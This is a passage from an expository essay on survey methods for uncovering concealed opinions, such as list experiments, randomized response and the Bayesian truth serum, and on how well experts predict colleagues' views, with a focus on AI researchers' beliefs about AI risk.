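A more likely problem is that people react to the format. Someone might agree that society is "mostly fair" when a pollster asks only about that, but not count it in a list of statements they feel more strongly about. The extra statement might also make them reconsider the others. If adding it lowered people's counts of the other statements by an average of 0.2, a true figure of 27% would come out as 7%. Checking this would require the full distribution of counts for each list, and preferably a second list with different ordinary statements.

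Fewer people may trust the government than say so, as the poll found, but the size of the gap is much less certain. At least one result from the following year is closer to the usual range. Weigel's *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, an interview with the head of Populace, reports that 47% of Americans publicly supported the work of DOGE, a government cost-cutting programme, and 37% did so privately.

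### From the public to a field of experts

Suppose 40% of AI researchers say in a survey that catastrophe is a serious risk. If researchers understated their worry by 12 points, the larger of Blair and colleagues' two overall averages, the true share would be 52%. If they overstated it by that much, the true share would be 28%. An error of this size could turn a minority into a narrow majority, but it couldn't turn a field where 10% say they are worried into one where nearly everyone is, or the reverse.

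These averages describe how people answer surveys, most of which promise some privacy. They are weak evidence of how much further the same people might shift their answers on a conference stage or in a signed letter. Researchers' answers to a survey with almost no sensitivity bias could still differ greatly from what they say under their own names.

Experts will probably differ from the public even in a survey. Members of the public usually answer a stranger's questions about subjects their careers don't depend on. An AI researcher may be answering someone in the same field, about the technology their employer sells or the danger their institute exists to reduce, and so could have more to lose than a typical respondent. Researchers also know how easily data can identify people. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that a postcode, gender and date of birth can identify 87% of Americans.

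Other differences could make experts more candid. Many argue for a living and may enjoy disagreeing. They should also find indirect questions easier to follow, which would reduce careless errors. In Mississippi, 61% of respondents with a degree reported that their practice coin had landed heads, versus 67% of those without one, so education seemed to help a little. But Populace found that college graduates were among the groups that most often had large gaps between their public and private answers. If those gaps are real, education doesn't make people more open.

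Most of the studies behind the averages also assume that everyone feels pressure in the same direction. That is reasonable for vote selling but not for AI risk, where some people might overstate their concern and others understate it, so the errors could cancel out.

A list experiment on AI researchers would probably be too small to show how much they hide their views. With 500 respondents, it would give a better estimate than a direct question only if the bias in direct answers was more than about 8 points, and it would reliably detect that bias only if it was about 23 points or more. If the bias were 5 points, asking researchers directly on a well-protected form would give the better estimate.

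## Can rewards for honesty reveal what experts conceal?

Indirect questions protect people who tell the truth but don't reward them for it. In a 2004 paper in *Science*, Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a way to reward honesty. His scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. The investigator doesn't need to know the right answers, so the rule can score answers about opinions and private behaviour, where only the respondent knows the truth.

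### How the score works

Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each possible answer. The score has two parts, which Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, define as follows:

information score = ln(actual share giving the respondent's answer ÷ predicted share)

prediction score = α × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(respondent's prediction ÷ actual share)

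The predicted share in the first line is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the nth root of the product of all n predictions). The positive constant α sets how much the prediction counts.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers a yes-or-no question about risk. They all predict that 20% will say "yes", but 30% do. Everyone who said "yes" gets an information score of ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = ln 1.5 = 0.41, and everyone who said "no" gets ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = ln 0.875 = −0.13. "No" is still the majority answer, but it scores worse because it was less common than the researchers had predicted.

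An exactly correct prediction gets a prediction score of zero, the highest possible. With α set to 1, the researchers who predicted 20% each lose 0.03 points, and someone who had predicted 5% would lose 0.32. At this value of α, all the scores add up to zero, so respondents compete with one another for the reward.

### Why honesty pays

The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. This false consensus effect is partly reasonable, though it can look like a bias. A person who knows nothing else about a group has a sample of one, and should expect a view to be somewhat more common if they hold it. People who don't hold the view predict that it is less common, which lowers the collective prediction. Each person can therefore expect their own view to be more common than the group predicts.

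For example, suppose everyone initially thinks there is an even chance that a view is held by 60% of the field or by 20%. Someone who holds the view should raise the chance of the 60% figure to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%, and so predict that half the field will say "yes". Someone who doesn't hold it should lower that chance to a third, and predict 33%. If everyone else is honest, the information scores are:

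| Answer | Score if 60% hold the view | Score if 20% hold it | Average expected by a person who holds it | Average expected by a person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to do better by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

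Prelec's general proof assumes that respondents share a common prior, meaning they would all have the same expectations about the group if they set their own views aside. The investigator doesn't need to know those expectations. The proof also assumes that there are many respondents, so that one person's answer barely changes the totals, and that respondents care only about maximizing their expected score.

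Honesty is one equilibrium, but if everyone expected everyone else to swap "yes" and "no", swapping would score just as well. A more realistic danger is that many people already hide their view. Suppose half of those who hold the view in the example deny it. If everyone allows for this in their predictions, the expected gain from honesty for someone who holds the view falls from 0.30 points to 0.17. If nobody allows for it, "yes" is rarer than predicted, and people who hold the view score an average of −0.58 for admitting it and +0.26 for denying it.

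### What the reward leaves out

The score rewards honest answers whether or not they are accurate, so if a whole field sincerely held a mistaken view about AI, its members could earn as much for stating it as for stating a correct one.

The reward also does not remove the fear of exposure. In the example, honesty is worth 0.30 points to someone who holds the view, or $3 if the investigator pays $10 a point. A researcher who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that an honest answer will leak and cost them a $200,000 job would lose $200 on average. Paying people individually can make this fear worse, because the investigator needs a way to link each score to the person who earned it.

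### Two thousand psychologists

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec avoided individual payments in a survey they published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked about ten questionable research practices, most of which can make results look stronger than they are. Of these psychologists, 2,155 responded, though a third of them didn't finish the survey. For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever done it, what percentage of psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it.

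The survey was anonymous, and the reward was a donation to one of five charities. Respondents in the serum group chose the charity and learned that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to an algorithm published in *Science*. They received a link to Prelec's article but no explanation of the formula. The control group learned only that the investigators would make a donation on each respondent's behalf.

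| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted by serum group | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Checking for a significant result before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Checking the effect on the results before deciding whether to exclude data | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
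| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 42% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Rounding down a p-value, a measure of statistical significance | 22.0% | 23.3% | 39% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Claiming without good grounds that factors such as gender made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% | 13% |
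| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

Excluding falsification, the average admission rate was 33.0% in the control group and 36.6% in the serum group. Only two of the ten differences met the study's threshold for statistical significance, those for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. Admissions of falsifying data almost tripled, from 6 to 17 per 1,000 people, but chance could plausibly explain the increase.

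The serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people hide what they are most ashamed of. But this pattern was no longer statistically significant when falsification was excluded. John, Loewenstein and Prelec also couldn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of asking people to be truthful.

Offering more answer choices may have increased admissions more than the serum did. In a smaller survey, 133 people at a conference answered questions about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8. Those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0, about 60% more. In the main survey, the serum increased admissions by about 11%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different people and different lists,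 but it suggests that some people answer "no" when they have engaged in a practice only a few times.

The last column of the table is the geometric mean of three estimates of how common each practice is, all from the serum group. The first is the share who admitted to the practice, and the second is the average guess about how many psychologists had done it. The third is the share who admitted it divided by the average guess about what share of those who had done it would admit it. If 20% admitted a practice, and people guessed that 40% had done it and that half of those would admit it, the third estimate would be 20% ÷ 0.5 = 40%, and the combined figure would be the cube root of 20 × 40 × 40, or about 32%.

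Guesses about colleagues strongly influence this procedure's results. The combined estimate for falsifying data is about five times the share of the serum group who said they had done it.

### Ever or often?

In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, the best-known criticism of the survey, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) argue that several of its questions were so broad that careful researchers would have to say "yes". For example, no journal has room for every measure in a study, and most experimenters run small pilot studies they never publish. People also feel awkward giving the same answer to every question on a list, which might have encouraged a few more admissions.

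Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz's more serious objection is that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't show how often people do it. Almost everyone has told a lie, but that doesn't mean most statements are lies. John, Loewenstein and Prelec had suggested that some of the practices might be the "prevailing research norm", but their questions couldn't establish that.

To measure frequency, Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society. They narrowed the wording of seven questions, and asked anyone who admitted to a practice what percentage of their published findings it had affected. They then estimated

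prevalence = share who have ever done it × average share of their findings affected

47% of respondents said they had ever presented an unexpected finding as predicted, but the estimated prevalence of this practice was 10%. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across the ten practices, the share of respondents who said they had ever used a practice was about five times its estimated prevalence.

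Fiedler and Schwarz also report that fewer Germans than Americans admitted to the practices in the first place. This wasn't true of every practice. The German figure of 47% for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted is well above the American figures, and the 22% for rounding is almost the same. The surveys differed in country and in much of their wording, so the comparison can't show why admissions differed. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy in 2017, 47.9% of psychologists admitted to leaving out outcome measures, compared with more than 60% in the American survey.

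Another test casts doubt on the guesses about colleagues. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate how often each practice occurred across all the hypotheses that behavioural scientists test. Their estimates should have been far lower than the share of scientists who had ever used the practice, but they almost matched the American admission rates. The students may have judged by how familiar each practice sounded. If the American psychologists did the same, the combined estimates are much less reliable than the admission rates.

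John, Loewenstein and Prelec anticipated part of this criticism in their original article, accepting that leaving out a measure can be reasonable and that a "yes" could come from someone who had used a practice once or who used it all the time. Among the conference-goers who could say how often they had used a practice, 64% of admissions were "once or twice" and only 10% were "frequently". A later cross-national study, *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, also reports that involvement in questionable practices is widespread but not systematic. The 2012 survey is therefore better evidence about how many psychologists have ever used a questionable practice than about how much of their published work is affected.

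### Randomized response with scientists

In the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) used a different method to ask researchers about misconduct. They invited academics in every field and received 6,813 completed surveys, as they report in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They used randomized response only for the two most sensitive questions because the technique takes longer. An outside polling company sent the invitations and passed on the answers without names, email addresses or internet addresses.

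In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3% of researchers had made up data or results, and 4.2% had manipulated them. An estimated 8.3% had done at least one of these, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 10.3%. In earlier surveys, usually 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to misconduct.

The Dutch and American results don't show that randomized response works better than the serum. In the American serum group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data. The Dutch estimate for manipulation among social and behavioural scientists, the group closest to psychologists, was 2.0%, with an interval from 0% to 4.6%, which is compatible with the American figures both with and without the serum. The Dutch estimate for either kind of misconduct in this group was higher, at 5.7%, but the American question may not have covered both kinds.

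The higher Dutch figures could also include honest people whom the method counted as guilty, as happened with the dice players in Höglinger and Jann's experiment. If 1.5% of researchers had manipulated data and the method wrongly counted 2.8% of the others as guilty, the estimate would be 1.5% + (0.985 × 2.8%), or about 4.3%. Gopalakrishna and colleagues had no way to check individual answers. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions that supported the survey, the only ones for which they could calculate it, so the people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't.

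The Dutch team asked directly about 11 less serious practices, such as keeping poor notes or citing sources selectively. Respondents rated how often they did each on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). While 51.3% gave at least one practice a score of 5 or more, no single practice was rated that high by more than 17.5%. Many researchers will evidently admit to frequent minor failings without a reward or a chance device, at least on an anonymous form.

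### Does the serum change people's answers?

Some early tests of the serum were encouraging. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2017) tried it with coin flips and dice rolls, where the investigator knows how often each result should occur, and their results supported the method. Philipp Schoenegger then found that it changed people's answers to four of seven questions from philosophy and psychology. Researchers who got weaker results often suspected that participants hadn't understood the method or believed in it.

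Schoenegger's result didn't survive a repeat of the experiment. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, published their methods and planned analysis before collecting data from 706 people in the United Kingdom. They wanted to know whether the serum itself had caused the earlier effect, or whether extra money or the task of predicting other people's answers had done so. They randomly assigned participants to four groups:

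| Group | Bonus | When participants made predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | After answering all the questions |
| Extra money | £1 for the top third, supposedly for the quality of their answers | After answering all the questions |
| Prediction | None | Alongside each question |
| Serum | £1 for the top third, for truthful answers | Alongside each question |

The serum group's answers didn't differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions, though one narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.007, with a p-value of 0.007006. Schoenegger and Verheyen take these results as evidence that any effect is small, but they don't rule out smaller effects that could still matter.

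A few differences also appeared between other pairs of groups, including a hint that people answer the questions differently when they also make predictions. But the tests behind these results treated one group's answers as if they contained no random error, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Tests that allowed for error in both groups found no significant differences.

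This null result is only modest evidence about sensitive questions. The participants gave their opinions on subjects such as free choice, the nature of truth and the morality of torture. Most of them probably had little reason to hide what they thought, so a reward for honesty would not have changed their answers much.

Neville and Williams chose more sensitive material. They asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries how much they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people". One group received only ordinary payment. Two other groups could also earn bonuses under the serum, and one of these received its first bonus halfway through, to show that the investigators would keep their promise.

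Claire Neville and Matt Williams expected the serum to increase agreement with these statements, since people might be reluctant to admit to such views, but it lowered agreement instead. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score was 25.0 with ordinary payment, 23.1 with the serum, and 22.9 with the serum and an early bonus. They had planned to test only for an increase, so by their own rules the prediction failed, but the drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

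One possible reason is that telling people an algorithm would judge their answers made them more anxious to give respectable ones. Another is that Neville and Williams misjudged which answers were respectable. In a young sample, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may be the conventional view, and disagreeing may take more thought.

The serum may also have reduced careless answering. Someone who ticks boxes at random will score about 30 on average, so getting careless people to pay attention would lower the group's score. However, 29% of the ordinary-payment group would have to have answered at random to explain the full difference of about 2 points. Schoenegger and Verheyen cite research in which about 10% of online participants failed attention checks, and that rate of careless answering would explain only about a third of the difference.

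Neither experiment involved experts, and the bonuses were tiny. But the two studies that published their plans in advance both failed to find the expected benefit, and the second raises the possibility that the serum makes people less candid. These results give little reason to trust the method with a new group of respondents.

### Applying the serum to AI risk

Prelec designed the serum for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those about AI catastrophe. But this also makes it hard to tell whether the serum has worked. In the psychology survey, people presumably wouldn't confess to misconduct they hadn't committed, so more admissions probably meant more honesty. AI researchers may hide high estimates of risk in some workplaces and low ones in others, so higher estimates under the serum wouldn't necessarily be more honest.

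The assumption of a common prior is a greater problem. AI researchers disagree about the risk and about what their colleagues secretly think. An unworried researcher who suspects that colleagues are hiding their fears might expect 50% of respondents to say that catastrophe is a serious risk, but expect the collective prediction of that share to be only 30%. "Yes" would then score ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 0.51 and "no" would score ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) = −0.34, so the researcher would expect to earn more by pretending to be worried.

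The reverse can happen to a worried researcher who thinks that much of the alarm is for show. If they expect 30% to say "yes" and the collective prediction to be 50%, "no" would score 0.34 and "yes" would score −0.51. In both cases, the serum would reward the answer that fits the researcher's theory about colleagues, whatever they privately believe about AI.

Most respondents won't do this calculation, and the psychologists' instructions didn't include the formula. But AI researchers often train models with similar logarithmic scores and could easily look the method up. An investigator might do better to explain it and ask for honest answers than to hope that nobody will exploit it.

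Fiedler and Schwarz's criticism also applies to questions about candour. If asked "Have you ever stated a lower or higher risk than you believed?", someone who once softened an answer for a nervous relative would have to say yes, as would someone who once exaggerated to end an argument. Asking how often this happened in the past year, and in front of whom, would give a much better idea of how far public statements differ from beliefs.

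The investigator would also need a large control group. If the serum raised the share saying "yes" from 33.0% to 36.6%, as it did the psychologists' average admission rate, a study would need about 2,700 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change on a single question. With a few hundred respondents, the investigator would learn little about whether the reward made anyone more honest. The predictions could still be worth collecting without a reward, since they show what researchers think their colleagues will say.

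## Do experts know what their colleagues believe?

Investigators can check an expert's prediction of what colleagues believe by surveying those colleagues, though they can't check the expert's own private opinion. Surveys of philosophers, language researchers and people who work on AI safety have found that experts sometimes misjudge opinion in their own field by 20 or 30 percentage points. Part of this error is real ignorance of what colleagues think, and the rest comes from the way people guess at any number they don't know.

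### Asking for a prediction

In the usual design, respondents say whether they agree with a statement and then predict what percentage of a defined group will agree with it. The investigator calculates

average error = average predicted share − actual share

If 30% of a field hold a view and its members predict, on average, that 45% do, the field overestimates support for the view by 15 percentage points. Investigators usually treat an error too large to be due to chance as evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

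Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If the true figure is 30%, and half the respondents predict 10% while the other half predict 50%, the average prediction is right even though everyone is off by 20 points. These respondents don't know what their colleagues think, but they don't all err in the same direction. For this reason, some investigators also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error.

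Because the survey provides the right answer, investigators can pay for accurate predictions without a method as elaborate as the Bayesian truth serum. But the payment rule affects which prediction is best. Suppose a researcher thinks the true share is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If the bonus shrinks with the square of the error, their best prediction is 40%, the average of the two. If only predictions within five points of the truth earn a bonus, a prediction of 40% can't earn it, so they should pick 20% or 60%. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, David Bourget and David Chalmers, who surveyed philosophers, explain that they considered a prize for the closest predictions but decided against it because it might encourage people with no idea to guess.

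An investigator can pay for accurate predictions only of something they will measure, which is usually colleagues' survey answers. Suppose 60% of a laboratory privately worry about AI catastrophe but only 40% would admit it in a survey. A member who understands this should predict 40%. The prediction would match the survey exactly, but it would show only that the member knows how colleagues answer surveys, not that they know what colleagues believe. The same would be true in a laboratory where 40% worry and 60% say they do.

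### Two ways to look ignorant

One complication is the false consensus effect, or projection, in which people start from their own view when they guess what others believe. *Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* cites 1985 research by Nisbett and Kunda that found this effect. Suppose 30% of a field are worried about catastrophe. The worried members guess that 40% are, and the others guess 20%. The average guess is (0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 20) = 26%, only four points too low.

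Projection distorts survey results more when some people are more likely than others to respond. If worried researchers were twice as likely to take the survey, they would make up 46% of respondents, and the average guess would be 29%. The investigator would report that researchers underestimate the share of their colleagues who are worried by 17 points. If unworried researchers were twice as likely to respond, 18% of respondents would be worried, the average guess would be 24%, and researchers would seem to overestimate that share.

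Projection rarely explains all of people's error about what others believe. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a survey in which very liberal respondents underestimated public support for climate policy by about 22 percentage points and very conservative ones by about 33. Every group's estimate was at least 20 points too low. The error was almost as large among people with doctorates (27 points) as among people who had finished 12 years of school without a diploma (28 points).

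The other complication is that people who are unsure tend to give a moderate number. Guay, Marghetis, Wong and Landy used this to explain why people overestimate the size of minority groups. As Kardosh and Sklar (2026) describe the idea in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, uncertainty pulls each estimate towards what a person would expect of such groups in general. A simple version is

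guess = w × true share + (1 − w) × prior expectation

where w is the weight people give to what they actually know. If w is 0.5 and the prior expectation is 50%, people will guess 30% for a view that 10% hold, and 70% for a view that 90% hold. Drift towards the middle therefore makes rare views look overestimated and common ones underestimated, even when nobody has a false impression of any particular group.

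This matters for AI risk because the most striking opinions are at the extremes. If 10% of a field thought catastrophe was nearly certain and another 10% thought it was impossible, members who were asked about each view separately would guess 30% for both. They would appear to think their field much more polarised than it is.

Rasha Kardosh and Asael Sklar, who disagree with Guay and colleagues, think that drift is only part of the explanation. They argue that people notice and remember whatever is rare, and so overestimate how common it is. In their experiments, people looked at sets of faces that were 45% Black and estimated, on average, that more than half were Black. Drift towards an expectation between 0% and 50% can't produce an estimate above 50%. In another experiment, participants overestimated a minority of Black faces more than an equally small minority of White ones, although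 drift should have affected both estimates equally.

This reasoning is about faces and may not fully carry over to opinions, but it gives investigators a useful test. Drift can explain a guess that lies between the true figure and the middle of the scale. It does not easily explain a guess on the far side of the middle, or one that is further from the middle than the true figure.

### Philosophers on philosophers

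The PhilPapers Survey of 2009 asked philosophers for their views on 30 classic questions. Bourget and Chalmers approached 1,974 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 answered. In a "metasurvey", 216 members of the same group predicted the results.

Some of the predictions were far off. Leaving aside people who chose neither side, the philosophers expected 68% of their colleagues to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46% did. They expected an even split over whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, but 71% thought there was. The group picked the wrong view as the most popular in four of the 30 cases, and its average guess was within 1.2 percentage points of the truth in five. The typical individual guess was off by about 15 points.

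Drift could explain much of this. In 19 of the 30 cases, philosophers correctly expected a majority view, or a close contest, and underestimated how large the majority was. Drift can't explain the result on aesthetic value, because the true figure of 46% was already close to the middle and the guess was well past it.

The philosophers also underestimated how many colleagues shared their own views, by 2.5 points on average. Projection would raise this average, but drift toward 50% would lower it. If 70% hold a view and everyone guesses 60%, the 70% underestimate their own side by 10 points and the other 30% overestimate theirs by 10 points, so the average error is (0.7 × −10) + (0.3 × 10) = −4 points. The philosophers may well have projected their views onto colleagues, with drift offsetting the effect in the average.

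### Language researchers in 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace was running a survey of machine learning researchers about the future of AI, and invited readers of a blog to predict the median answers before anyone else saw them. She wrote in *Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016) that it would be good to know if people thinking about AI's future were as wrong about AI researchers' views as philosophers were about one another's.

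*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a more formal attempt, a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) completed it.

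Respondents said whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with 32 statements. They had no neutral option but could decline to take a side. They then predicted what percentage of the target group would agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band to calculate averages.

The last column of the table below is a rough allowance for drift. A straight line fitted to all 32 pairs of figures gives

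predicted share = 25.3 + (0.44 × actual share)

as if respondents had moved a little over halfway from the truth towards 45%. The column shows what this line would lead one to expect.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted | Prediction expected from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | 33% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% | 36% |
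| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 41% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% | 48% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% | 51% |
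| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | 57% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 61% |
| NLP focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | 64% |

The largest error was about scaling, the use of more data and computing power. Respondents thought almost half their colleagues believed scaling would be enough, when only about one in six did. Drift can explain roughly half of this 30-point error. The rest suggests that enthusiasts for scaling were disproportionately prominent. By contrast, drift alone would produce the 23-point error about benchmarks, so that error is little evidence about NLP in particular.

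The clearest misperception in the table may be a less dramatic one. Half the field thought that important problems would need expert-designed assumptions, but respondents predicted 37%, which is further from the middle than the truth. (One passage of the article gives the prediction as 31%, but its chart shows 37%.)

Respondents predicted that 37% of their colleagues would agree with the statement on catastrophe, and 36% did. They also judged the split over AGI well. If NLP researchers were privately much more or much less worried than their colleagues supposed, these predictions would probably have been less accurate.

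The match is less precise than it looks because respondents chose bands, not exact percentages. If every respondent had known that 36% would agree, all of them would have chosen 20–40%, and the average prediction would have been 30%. An accurate average also doesn't mean that most individuals were accurate. On government regulation of NLP, 41% agreed and the average prediction was 35%, but 31% of respondents had predicted no more than 20%. Nor did greater confidence mean greater accuracy. In their longer preprint, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report that people who were "completely confident" in their predictions had a mean absolute error of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

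### Were the guesses wrong, or was the sample?

Respondents predicted the views of 6,323 people, but the investigators could compare those predictions only with the views of the 327 who replied. If those 327 were unusual, an accurate prediction would look like a mistake. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Nearly three quarters of respondents were academics.

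Respondents predicted that 61% would say private companies have too much influence on the field, but 77% did. According to Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. If the field were split evenly between the two groups, about 70% would agree, still more than predicted. The prediction would be right only if about seven in eight NLP researchers worked in industry. The mix of employers among respondents therefore explains some of the error on this statement, but probably not all of it.

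The question on catastrophe is more ambiguous. Some readers take "plausible" to mean likely, and others take it to mean barely possible. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than all-out nuclear war. Others found the idea ridiculous because they thought nobody would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. Respondents predicting their colleagues' answers therefore had to guess how their colleagues interpreted the question as well as what they believed.

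Michael and colleagues also suggest treating the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling. A respondent may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to, or because they think the conventional wisdom needs correcting. Michael and colleagues argue that this should affect answers and predictions equally, so the two can still be compared. That is reasonable if respondents allow for signalling when they predict their colleagues' answers. If they predict what colleagues sincerely think instead, the answers and predictions measure different things.

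The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people outside the field had an opinion about AI risk. Both the answers and the predictions may no longer hold.

Prelec, who invented the truth serum, has proposed with two colleagues that an answer is more likely to be correct when it proves more popular than people predicted. The idea is that people who know something unusual also know that others don't. By this rule, the sceptics about scaling were right, since 83% of respondents rejected the statement and only 53% were expected to. Language models have improved enormously since then, but through new training methods as well as greater scale, so it is hard to say whether the sceptics were right. On catastrophe, the prediction and the result were only a point apart, so the rule doesn't support either side. Michael and colleagues also note that the rule has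 a mixed record on predictions of the future.

### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that works on AI safety, ran two surveys that are more directly about people who worry about AI. One covered about 125 technical alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. The other covered about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Both groups gave their own views and then said what they thought their community as a whole believed.

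The effective altruists overestimated their movement's support for work on AI risk and other threats to human survival. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 for these causes on a five-point scale, but the actual average was 3.84. They also expected the movement to consider these causes the most promising, but respondents rated global health, animal welfare and research on how to set priorities highest. AE Studio pointed out that the predictions matched where the movement's large funders put their money. Members may have inferred their peers' opinions from the funders' choices.

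Alignment researchers knew which lines of research their colleagues favoured, but they were less accurate about their colleagues' views on broader questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Most also didn't regard work on making AI more capable as incompatible with work on making it safe, though they thought their colleagues would. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

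AE Studio described these results as resembling a false consensus effect. The results are closer to pluralistic ignorance, since respondents attributed to their colleagues a view they didn't hold themselves. If the findings are right, alignment researchers in 2024 thought their field was more alarmed than it was, at least about timing and the chances of success. Even so, more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

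The way AE Studio asked for predictions makes some of the errors hard to measure. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X" instead of estimating a percentage. If 60% of a community agree with X, 40% disagree, and everyone knows it, all of them might say that the community as a whole believes X. A chart of both sets of answers would then show 60% agreeing and 100% "predicting" agreement, although nobody had made a mistake. Comparing average ratings, as with the figures of 3.84 and 4.43, partly avoids this problem.

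The sampling also drew criticism. AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible one. A reader who had abandoned the survey partway argued that it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare, and that researchers might not be candid with a company few of them had heard of. AE Studio replied that its respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations, about 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It added that $40 for 15 minutes is $160 an hour.

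The list of employers helps answer the objection that respondents weren't real alignment researchers, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that they were junior. It also doesn't show how many respondents came from each employer. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner than newcomers did, respondents could have judged the field's views correctly and misjudged only the views of other respondents.

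### Psychologists who keep quiet

In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues looked at how silence could distort a profession's view of what its own members believe. They first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions psychologists consider taboo, and drew up a list of ten. The list included claims that academia discriminates against Black people, that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives, and that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution.

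In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at leading American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it. For each conclusion, professors rated how confident they were that it was true or false, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs if the subject came up, for example at a conference. For every one of the ten conclusions, some professors were 100% certain it was true and others were 100% certain it was false.

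Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. This would make the conclusions seem less widely believed than they are, even to someone who listens to everyone who speaks.

Almost all the professors worried about social consequences if they spoke openly. Tenured professors reported as much fear as untenured ones, including fear of being fired. Yet most opposed punishing colleagues over moral objections to their conclusions, and said they felt contempt for people who petition to have papers withdrawn for such reasons. The fear could still be realistic, even if everyone knew that most of the profession was tolerant, because a few hostile colleagues can do a lot of harm to a career.

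Professors reported how reluctant they would feel to speak openly, which may differ from how they act. About 10% of those invited took part. They resembled the wider group in age, sex, rank and politics, but Clark and colleagues accept that people who censor themselves on these subjects may also avoid surveys about them. These results also don't show which AI researchers keep quiet, if any. If worried researchers keep quiet in some workplaces and unworried ones in others, people could underestimate their colleagues' concern in the first and overestimate it in the second.

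### Telling people the truth

If people act on mistaken beliefs about their peers, correcting those beliefs should change what they do. The best-known test is a field experiment in Saudi Arabia by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, published in 2020 as *Misperceived Social Norms*. At the time, husbands there usually had the final say over whether their wives worked.

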